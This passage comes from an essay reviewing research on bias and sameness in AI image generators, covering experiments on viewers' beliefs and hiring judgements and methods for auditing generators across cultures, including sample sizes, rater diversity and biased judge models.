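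Sim and colleagues also found that more frequent users of image generators expressed more sexist views. The pictures could have caused this, but so could differences in who uses the tools.

### Attractive faces and job applicants

Narrow pictures could also affect how people judge the real people they meet. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* tests this for attractiveness, a trait that several reward models favour. In the first part, 550 American adults rated 760 generated faces and 614 photographs of real people from 1 to 7, all cropped to hide hair, clothes and background. The photographs averaged 3.10. Faces from all 23 generators with enough rated pictures averaged higher, by 0.34 points for Stable Diffusion 3 at the low end and 2.06 points for GPT Image 1.5 at the high end. Generated faces also scored significantly higher than photographs in each of six broad racial and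 ethnic categories.

To compare races and nationalities more closely, the researchers scored 51,300 generated faces with three automatic measures of attractiveness. The top-scoring group varied by measure, but faces from prompts for Ethiopian, Black and Nigerian people took the last three places on all three. On the main measure's five-point scale, white people scored 0.23 points higher than Black people in real photographs and 0.61 points higher in generated images. The generators therefore seem to have flattered white people more than Black people. This evidence is weaker than the human ratings because the main measure's correlation with those ratings was only 0.48, just below the minimum of 0.50 that the researchers had set in advance.

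How much more attractive generated faces score than real ones depends heavily on which photographs they are compared with. On the main automatic measure, generated faces scored almost two standard deviations above the standardised portraits in the Chicago Face Database, but only 0.06 above MEBeauty, a photo collection made for research on facial beauty. Generated faces also varied more in attractiveness than the photographs did, which is evidence against the idea that they are all equally attractive. But that variation partly reflects differences between the 27 systems, so the faces from any one system may vary less.

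For the second part, 570 American adults rated applicants for a customer service job. They all rated the same four candidates first and were then split at random into three groups of about 190. Each group went on to rate twenty more profiles. Twelve of these were test candidates, whose qualifications and real photographs were the same for every group. The other eight had unedited photographs in one group, retouched versions of those photographs in another and generated faces in the third. The table shows the average results for the twelve test candidates.

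| | Unedited photographs | Retouched photographs | Generated faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitability for hiring (1–7) | 5.26 | 5.26 | 5.07 |
| Sent to interview (per cent) | 77.4 | 78.2 | 72.5 |
| Trustworthiness (1–7) | 5.22 | 5.23 | 5.00 |

Seeing generated faces lowered suitability ratings by 0.15 points and trustworthiness ratings by 0.17, after adjustment for how strictly each person had rated the first four candidates. The differences from the unedited group in suitability, trustworthiness and interviews were all statistically significant, though only narrowly for suitability (P = 0.042) and interviews (P = 0.037). The retouched photographs had no measurable effect.

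The experiment does not show that being generated makes a face more harmful than a retouched one. The researchers had selected eight especially attractive generated faces, which averaged 5.75 in the earlier ratings, compared with 2.99 for the eight real people. The retouching was slight, imitating an app's one-tap filter, and nobody rated the retouched faces for attractiveness. Earlier research cited in the paper found that seeing very attractive people lowers the ratings of those who come next, so eight photographs of fashion models might have had the same effect, but the experiment did not include such a group. The generated set also had a different ethnic mix. Its faces were more attractive than even the best-rated generator's average of 5.16, so the result may not apply to ordinary output.

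The effect also would not necessarily change who gets a job. If an employer can interview only five people, marking every applicant down by the same amount leaves the same five at the top. The effect matters more when employers apply a fixed standard, or when only some applicants use generated portraits. In the experiment, candidates with generated faces scored slightly higher for suitability and trustworthiness than those with unedited photographs, but were not significantly more likely to get an interview.

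### What participants may have guessed

Participants sometimes change their answers because they have guessed what the researchers expect, which psychologists call a demand effect. The survey by AlDahoul and colleagues is especially open to this, because somebody who has just recorded the race of six chefs and is then asked what percentage of chefs are white can easily see the connection. Participants who don't know the answer may also treat the pictures as a clue to it. Glickman and Sharot told participants that the pictures showed financial managers and then asked them to pick out financial managers again. Registering a plan in advance limits how researchers can analyse the answers, but doesn't stop participants from guessing what the researchers expect.

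The other two designs hide their purpose better. Sim and colleagues gave participants a different reason for looking at the pictures and measured reaction times, which people find harder to adjust than their opinions. In the hiring experiment, a participant who wanted to please the researchers had no obvious reason to mark down the twelve ordinary candidates. People may have noticed the fake portraits and become suspicious of everyone, since raters in the earlier study recognised these eight faces as generated 79 per cent of the time. But suspicion should have hurt the candidates with those portraits most, and participants rated them as slightly more trustworthy. The two better-disguised designs produced a null result for stereotyped pictures and a modest effect of unusually attractive faces, so I expect the effects in ordinary life to be smaller than the more transparent experiments suggest.

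### From minutes to years

In all four of these studies of generated pictures, people responded within one session. This can show that pictures cause a change, but not how long it lasts. Suppose that each day's pictures move a viewer's estimate by *a* percentage points, and that a share *k* of the accumulated shift survives until the next day. The shift then settles at

shift = *a* / (1 − *k*)

With *a* = 1, the viewer ends up 1 point away from the original estimate if the whole effect fades overnight, 2 points away if half survives, and 20 points away if 95 per cent survives. The experiments provide some evidence about *a* but none about *k*. The formula also assumes that every day has the same effect, but people would probably move less as their beliefs came closer to what the pictures show. It also leaves out the other pictures they see and the real people they meet.

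Evidence on whether the effect builds up within a session is mixed. The drift towards "sad" grew from block to block, but the hiring experiment showed no sign that each additional generated face lowered the ratings further. Glickman and Sharot say that further research must establish whether such effects last, and that even temporary ones could matter because so many people use AI.

People in the comparison groups saw no pictures during the experiments, but they had seen films, advertisements and magazine covers all their lives. Their answers may already reflect years of stereotyped pictures, in which case six more would add little. A short experiment could therefore find no effect even if long exposure has a large one, though a null result isn't evidence that it does.

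The surveys and the hiring experiment also had only American participants, and the results could differ elsewhere. If viewers treat each picture as one more person they have met, someone whose idea of Middle Eastern men rests on the equivalent of ten people, half of them bearded, would raise their estimate of the bearded share from 50 to 69 per cent after seeing six pictures of bearded men. A resident of Cairo who knows 200 such men, half of them bearded, would move only to about 51 per cent. Generated pictures would then have most influence on beliefs about groups that the viewer rarely meets, but none of these experiments tested that prediction.

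These experiments also tested only part of the original argument, which concerned ways of living out a value. Participants judged sex, race, beards, head covers and fitness for a job. No participants repeatedly viewed the same scene of success or family life and then described what a successful life or a normal family is.

### Any default can influence people

The mixed sets in the survey by AlDahoul and colleagues changed the answers to all four questions, more consistently than the uniform sets did. The researchers call this a reduction in bias, but they do not report comparing the answers with employment statistics. Only one person in six in the mixed set of chefs was white, far below the white share of the American population, so a viewer who took that set as a fair sample would have formed a false belief about chefs. The diversity rules that developers add may therefore influence viewers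 too, whether or not they make the pictures more accurate.

Written descriptions can also push people toward stereotypes or away from them. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, participants chose character traits for men and women after reading descriptions by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model. Stereotyped descriptions made their choices more stereotyped, and descriptions that challenged the stereotypes reversed the pattern. Influence can also be useful. In an experiment by Glickman and Sharot, people who estimated the movement of dots on a screen alongside an accurate algorithm became more accurate themselves.

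Defaults may also affect which pictures people share. Gao, Xia and Zhong (2025) ran five preregistered experiments with 2,994 American adults. According to a published summary of *Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content*, people were more likely to choose a stereotyped picture when more of the options were stereotyped. Making them aware of the stereotypes led some to correct their choices, but only when the stereotype seemed harmful.

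If every default has some influence, developers might ask people which one they want. When Sim and colleagues asked participants, fewer than 5 per cent preferred pictures that reverse gender stereotypes, the only kind that had weakened the association between men and brilliance. Most wanted pictures to show the real proportions of women and men in each job, or something closer to equality. *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions* also found a preference for the real proportions, in a survey of Americans chosen to match the population in age, sex and ethnicity.

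## How to test the claim across cultures and communities

Testing the worry is useful only if some result would count against it. Researchers should write down that result before they generate any images. The table lists such a result for each of the five claims.

| Claim | Prediction | Comparison needed | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images look alike | An open prompt gives fewer kinds of scene or style than people's own pictures of the subject | Equally many pictures by many photographers or illustrators, sorted by the same method | Equal or greater variety on most subjects |
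| The people look alike | Faces, ages and bodies vary less than among real people | Photographs of the same groups, measured with the same software | Equal variety in every group |
| Some cultures are the default | Prompts that name no place give pictures close to those of the same one or two countries | Pictures for many named countries, with prompts in several languages | The closest country changes with the prompt's language, or no country stands out |
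| The cause lies in training or in the makers' choices | Changing one stage changes the variety | The same prompts and starting noise before and after the change | Variety stays the same whichever stage changes |
| Viewers' outlook narrows | People who see ordinary generated pictures later name fewer ways of living | People assigned at random to varied pictures, or to the pictures they would otherwise have seen | No difference that matters, in a study large enough to find one |

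A small study will often find no difference even when there is one, so researchers need to define how small a difference counts as "equal". They might decide in advance that a 10 per cent loss of variety is the smallest that matters. If the whole confidence interval for the loss is below 10 per cent, the result counts against the claim. If the whole interval is above 10 per cent, the result supports the claim. If the interval includes 10 per cent, the question remains open.

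The audit of human values shows that a generator could, in principle, pass such a test. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues compared four models with people's answers on 21 values. The model's breadth fell below the 95 per cent range for people in 82 of the 84 comparisons, and the two exceptions were both on the same value.

Some results would change a claim without refuting it. If Hindi prompts for a family gave Indian-looking pictures and Portuguese prompts gave Brazilian-looking ones, no single culture would be the default everywhere, but the prompts in each language could still produce only one kind of family.

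### What to compare the pictures with

The choice of reference set can change whether a generator appears to show a group too often or too rarely. Suppose, as an invented example, that grandparents appear in 20 per cent of a generator's pictures of family dinners in some country. This is too often if the reference set is the country's households, since grandparents live in only 10 per cent of them. But grandparents appear in 25 per cent of local family photographs and half of local illustrators' pictures, and 40 per cent of people mention them when describing a family dinner, so the generator shows them too rarely by any of those measures.

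**Population statistics** suit claims about who exists. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) used three models to make 100 pictures per model for each of 150 prompts. Each prompt named a job, place or surname for which the US census gives racial shares. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo matched the census least closely overall but produced the widest range of skin tones.

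Mucher and colleagues let institutions decide which mix is fair, partly for legal reasons. The US Supreme Court has called racial balancing "patently unconstitutional", so a public school that made its supplier meet racial targets could be sued. Publishing measurements is arguably safer. Statistics also have gaps, since no census counts moods, camera angles or painting styles.

**Local photographs** cover clothes, rooms and streets, though people photograph weddings more often than washing-up. For most countries, no large and varied collection exists, so *GeoDiv* does without one. It has language models list the possible answers to questions about a picture, such as what a house is made of, and a vision-language model choose among them. The score is

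diversity = (exp(*H*) − 1) / (*n* − 1)

where *n* is the number of possible answers and *H* is the entropy of the answers, −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + …), with *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on as their shares. Equal shares score 1, and a single answer scores 0.

This method also compares the images with a reference, which is equal shares of everything on the list. Stable Diffusion 3.5 made 88 per cent of its British houses of brick, which may be close to the true share. If the rest were all stone, the score would be 0.44 with only brick and stone on the list, but 0.11 if the list also included three materials that no picture showed. For wealth, *GeoDiv* took as its ideal the full range from poverty to luxury, rather than showing every country as comfortable. None of the four models it tested came close to that range for any country.

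Pictures by many local artists are the best baseline for testing whether generators narrow visual culture. Fifty pictures by one illustrator would show only whether a generator's pictures are less varied than that person's. Commissioning the pictures is expensive either way, and illustrators have stock scenes of their own.

**People's own descriptions** are well suited to testing claims about values. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues call their comparison with survey answers an approximation, because the survey asked when a value matters, not what a picture of it should show. Researchers could make a closer comparison by giving people the generator's exact prompt and asking each person to describe one picture that fits it, mentioning only what a viewer could see.

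### Variety within each community

An audit that reports only the breadth of all the pictures pooled together can't distinguish a varied generator from one that gives each community its own stereotype. Suppose two generators each draw ten communities equally often. The first draws each community in a single stock scene, with a different scene for each community. The second draws every community in the same ten scenes, in equal shares. Both have a pooled breadth of 10, but within each community the first has a breadth of 1 and the second has a breadth of 10.

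*When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025) found models close to the stereotyped extreme. It tested how models draw objects, such as cars, for different demographic groups, using 20 pictures for each combination of model, object and group. In 852 combinations (26.6 per cent), all 20 pictures shared the same value for an attribute. In some models, the pictures for each group formed a tight cluster, separate from those of every other group.

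Imagen and Stable Diffusion XL looked more varied in that test, but this was partly because they didn't follow instructions. In 56.4 per cent of its pictures, Stable Diffusion XL showed people or several products, although the instructions ruled out both. Researchers should therefore measure variety only among pictures that fit the prompt, and report separately how many don't.

A test that compares the variety of generated faces across groups also needs real photographs, because face-recognition software rates some groups' real faces as more alike than others'. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) is a good example of such a test. The researchers had to discard 70 per cent of the West African faces from one generator, Z-Image-Turbo, as near-duplicates, against 26 per cent of the Northern European ones. The software ranked the groups in a similar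 order for real faces, so part of that gap could come from the software. But when the researchers compared each group's generated faces with real faces from the same group, the excess similarity was still about twice as large for the non-white groups.

A second generator in that study, FLUX.2 klein, made faces more alike overall than a Qwen model did, with an average similarity between different people of 0.33 against 0.15. But the gap between groups was smaller. Non-white faces had 1.1 times the excess sameness of white faces, against 2.2 times for the Qwen model. A study should therefore report both how alike the faces are on average and how much that differs between groups.

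An audit's result can also depend on how many people are in each picture. *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* (2026) reports that GPT Image 2 and Imagen 4 drew teams of software engineers with mixed skin tones and a more even balance of women and men than in their pictures of one engineer. An audit of teams alone would therefore have been too favourable. Even varied teams could be repetitive if 50 pictures all showed the same mixture of people.

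### How many pictures it takes to show an omission

The worry from Jyväskylä was partly about what generators leave out, and absence is harder to prove than presence. If a scene makes up a share *p* of a generator's output, the chance that *n* independent pictures all miss it is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If a generator draws a scene in 2 per cent of its pictures, the chance that an audit of 50 pictures misses it is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. To exclude a 2 per cent share with 95 per cent confidence, that chance must fall to 5 per cent. This takes log 0.05 / log 0.98 pictures, which rounds up to 149. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the share, which gives 150 here.

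The same formula shows that even when twenty pictures all share one attribute, as in the test of cars and other objects, alternatives could together make up as much as 14 per cent of the generator's output.

A researcher who checks for many scenes at once needs more pictures. If 20 scenes each have a 2 per cent share, a sample of 149 pictures will miss one of them on average by chance. To keep the risk of wrongly reporting any scene as missing below 5 per cent, the researcher needs about 297 pictures. Sorting errors also raise the number needed. If the software recognises a scene only 80 per cent of the time, a 2 per cent share looks like 1.6 per cent, and the researcher needs 186 pictures instead of 149 to check for a single scene.

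All this assumes that each picture is generated independently. If a product reuses parts of recent results, as the evaluators in *Back to the Communities* suspected of Gemini, 150 pictures made in one afternoon may provide only as much information as far fewer independent ones. Spreading the requests over several days and accounts would help.

### Raters inside and outside the community

People's judgements of whether a picture fits a place depend on where they live. Hall, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, collected more than 65,000 judgements from people in Africa, Europe and South-East Asia. Both of the generators they tested are now outdated, but their findings about raters are less so.

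Raters marked the regions where one might find the objects or backgrounds in 6,600 real and generated pictures of everyday things such as bags, cars and plates of food. Locals more often accepted plain things as typical of their region, such as a bag without a pattern or a car on an ordinary street. Outsiders more often accepted stereotypes, including simple cooking pots for South-East Asia and meat with potatoes for Europe. One rater in South-East Asia expected European backgrounds to be "classy or elegant". Some raters looked places up on Google, which lets stereotypes from the web influence the ratings.

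Hall and colleagues recommend using both locals and outsiders as raters, because a picture that outsiders accept and locals reject probably contains a stereotype. They also advise telling raters whether to follow a fixed definition or their own view. Their study had only one rater per region for each picture, so any single disagreement might reflect personal opinion. Its regions were also so large that a Kenyan could count as a local for a picture of Morocco.

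Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, used many more raters per picture. For their DIVE dataset, 637 people rated how harmful 1,000 prompts and their pictures were, giving 31,980 ratings in total. The raters came in nearly equal numbers from 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three generations and five ethnicities.

Overall agreement among raters was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. That figure overstates ordinary disagreement, because Rastogi and colleagues favored pictures that trained raters had already disagreed about. When a Black rater was compared with a white rater, the probability that the Black rater gave the higher harm score was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability that a woman gave a higher score than a man was 0.55, and for the youngest generation compared with the oldest it was only 0.503.

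Group membership therefore matters, but it leaves most of the disagreement unexplained. Rastogi and colleagues divided the agreement among each group's members by their agreement with everyone else. This ratio was highest for young Black raters, at about 1.4, but close to 1 for most groups. In most groups, members agreed with one another hardly more than with outsiders, so one Black or South Asian rater can't represent the rest of their group.

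The differences were still large enough to change verdicts. In a simulation with five-person panels, Black, Latino and South Asian panels each flagged 24 to 28 pictures, out of 450 chosen for possible bias, that panels drawn from everyone else would probably have passed. Raters trained in safety policy also missed many bias problems that the diverse raters saw. DIVE studies harm, not variety or cultural accuracy, so its numbers don't apply directly to homogenisation, but its method does.

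### Keeping disagreement in the results

Averaging ratings hides disagreement between communities, which is what this kind of study needs to find. Suppose two pictures both average 3 out of 5. All ten raters gave the first a 3, while the five women gave the second a 1 and the five men gave it a 5. A developer who sees only the averages will treat the pictures alike. A majority vote also hides a small community's views, because its members are outvoted whenever they disagree with everyone else.

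The simplest way to show disagreement within a culture is to publish the individual scores with enough detail about the raters to recalculate the results by subgroup. *Back to the Communities* asks evaluators to write a short statement of who they are and how they belong to the culture, which also records differences that census categories miss, such as having emigrated. If women find a set of pictures narrow and men don't, the report should give both results.

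The questions matter too. DIVE asked raters separately how harmful they found a picture and how harmful others would find it, and they generally gave lower scores for themselves. It also let them answer "unsure", so someone who didn't recognise a ritual didn't have to guess, and it collected 5,372 written comments. A study of sameness should show raters whole sets of pictures and name the feature to compare, because people judge variety badly when they aren't told what to look for. An open question at the end ("What do all these have in common?") could reveal a kind of sameness the researchers hadn't thought to count.

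### Judge models with biases of their own

No team can sort hundreds of thousands of pictures by hand, so models have to classify most of them, and those models can share the bias being tested. In *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities...*, Alsudais (2025) used DALL-E 3 and Google's Nano Banana Pro to generate 2,060 pictures of people of 206 nationalities cooking, jogging, playing football, drinking coffee or working on a laptop. People wore traditional dress in 28.4 per cent of the pictures, including some that showed sport.

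Alsudais then had three models, CLIP, ALIGN and GPT-4.1 mini, score how well the pictures fitted their prompts. Pictures with traditional dress scored higher when the prompt named the country, but this advantage shrank or reversed when Alsudais removed the country's name. A developer who used these scores to choose the best picture of a jogger from a given country would therefore tend to get a jogger in traditional dress. Hall and colleagues had similarly found that CLIP gave generated pictures of Africa and South-East Asia higher scores for regional fit than it gave more ordinary photographs.

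This suggests asking judge models narrow questions. "Is anyone wearing a suit?" leaves less room for bias than "Does this look Nigerian?" The judge should not see the prompt unless the question requires it. Scoring the same picture with and without the country's name shows how much the name affects the score.

Even narrow questions need checking against people in every community, because error rates can differ. If a judge finds a feature in a share *o* of the pictures, detects it correctly in a share *s* of the pictures that have it and wrongly reports it in a share *f* of those that don't, then

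true share = (*o* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Suppose a judge reports traditional dress in 30 per cent of the pictures of each of two countries, and detects 90 per cent of real cases in both. If its false alarm rate is 10 per cent for the first country, the true share there is 25 per cent. If the rate is 25 per cent for the second, because the judge mistakes ordinary patterned shirts for traditional dress, the true share there is only about 8 per cent.

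Native raters may be hardest to find in the countries where such checks matter most. *GeoDiv* compared its judge's ratings of wealth and upkeep with those of native raters and found fairly good agreement, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.69. But it left out Nigeria and Turkey because no raters were available, and Nigeria was among the countries the judge rated poorest.

Telling a model to answer as a member of a group is a poor substitute for asking the group. Rastogi and colleagues tried this with a small Gemma model. Its harm scores barely correlated with people's (0.02) when the instructions didn't mention a group, and correlated weakly (0.23) when they did. Adding examples of real ratings made no difference on average. A larger model might do better, but researchers would need human ratings to check that.

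### A combined study

One study could test all five claims, though not equally well. The sizes below are a proposal.

1. **Communities.** The researchers recruit eight communities in four countries, two in each, so that they can compare communities within a nation as well as between nations. Each community helps to choose the features and reference sets, and the team registers its predictions and margins publicly.
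2. **Prompts.** People in each community write 20 open prompts in their own language. This goes further than WORLDVIEW, for which Urman and colleagues had researchers from 12 national backgrounds draft prompts in English before translating them. Each prompt runs in three versions: in the local language, in English, and in the local language with the community named.
3. **Pictures.** Two public products and two downloadable models each draw every version 150 times, which makes 288,000 pictures. The researchers save the rewritten prompts, refusals, dates and version numbers. They also give a sample of the rewritten prompts to the downloadable models, which separates the effect of rewriting from that of the image model.
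4. **Judging.** Local raters write down what they expect before they see anything. In each community, 400 pictures, shown in sets, get 20 local ratings each, and outsiders rate the same sets. Judge models sort the rest, with separate error checks for each community.
5. **Effort.** Local people try to get a picture they would accept, and the researchers count the attempts. If some communities regularly need more attempts than others, the defaults cost them more. If nobody does, the charge of constraint fails.
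6. **Exposure.** Viewers see illustrated articles for four weeks. Chance decides whether the illustrations are ordinary generated pictures, a deliberately varied set, or photographs and drawings of the kind that publishers already used. A month later, in what looks like a separate survey, they describe a successful person and a normal family.

After each major model release, the team repeats everything except the exposure test. It mixes some old pictures in with the new ones, because otherwise a change in the raters' taste could look like a change in the generator. It keeps some prompts secret so that developers can't tune their models to the test. It also uses the same version of each judge model throughout.

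### Costs and weak points

Collecting the ratings would cost more than generating the pictures. At an assumed 4 cents each, the 144,000 pictures from public products would cost $5,760. DIVE paid its raters $22.50 for about 50 ratings, or 45 cents a rating. At that rate, the 64,000 local ratings would cost $28,800, and the same number from outsiders would bring the total for ratings to $57,600. Translators, organisers and the communities' own time would add to the cost.

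The exposure test costs much more because its effects are probably small. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations requires about 15.7 / *d*² people per group. For a tenth of a standard deviation, that is 1,570 people per group, or 4,710 across three groups. Giving each person one DIVE payment would cost about $106,000, and participants should be paid more than that for four weeks of reading. Drawing a separate conclusion about each community would require a sample this large in every one, so a realistic study would test exposure in one or two places.

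Small communities may not have enough raters. At 50 ratings per person, the plan needs 160 local raters in each community, far more than many disability organisations could supply. Asking the same few people after every release would tire them, and those who dropped out might differ from the remaining raters.

Public products are also hard to study reliably because companies can show different versions to different users without saying so. The evaluators in *Back to the Communities* noticed that a downloaded picture could differ from the one on the screen in its clothes and faces. Researchers could save both pictures to document the problem, but that would not solve it.

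The design is weakest at identifying what causes any narrowing, because outsiders can't retrain the public products. They can test the effects of training pictures, filters and preference tuning only on models whose makers release enough to retrain them, and the results may not hold for the products most people use.
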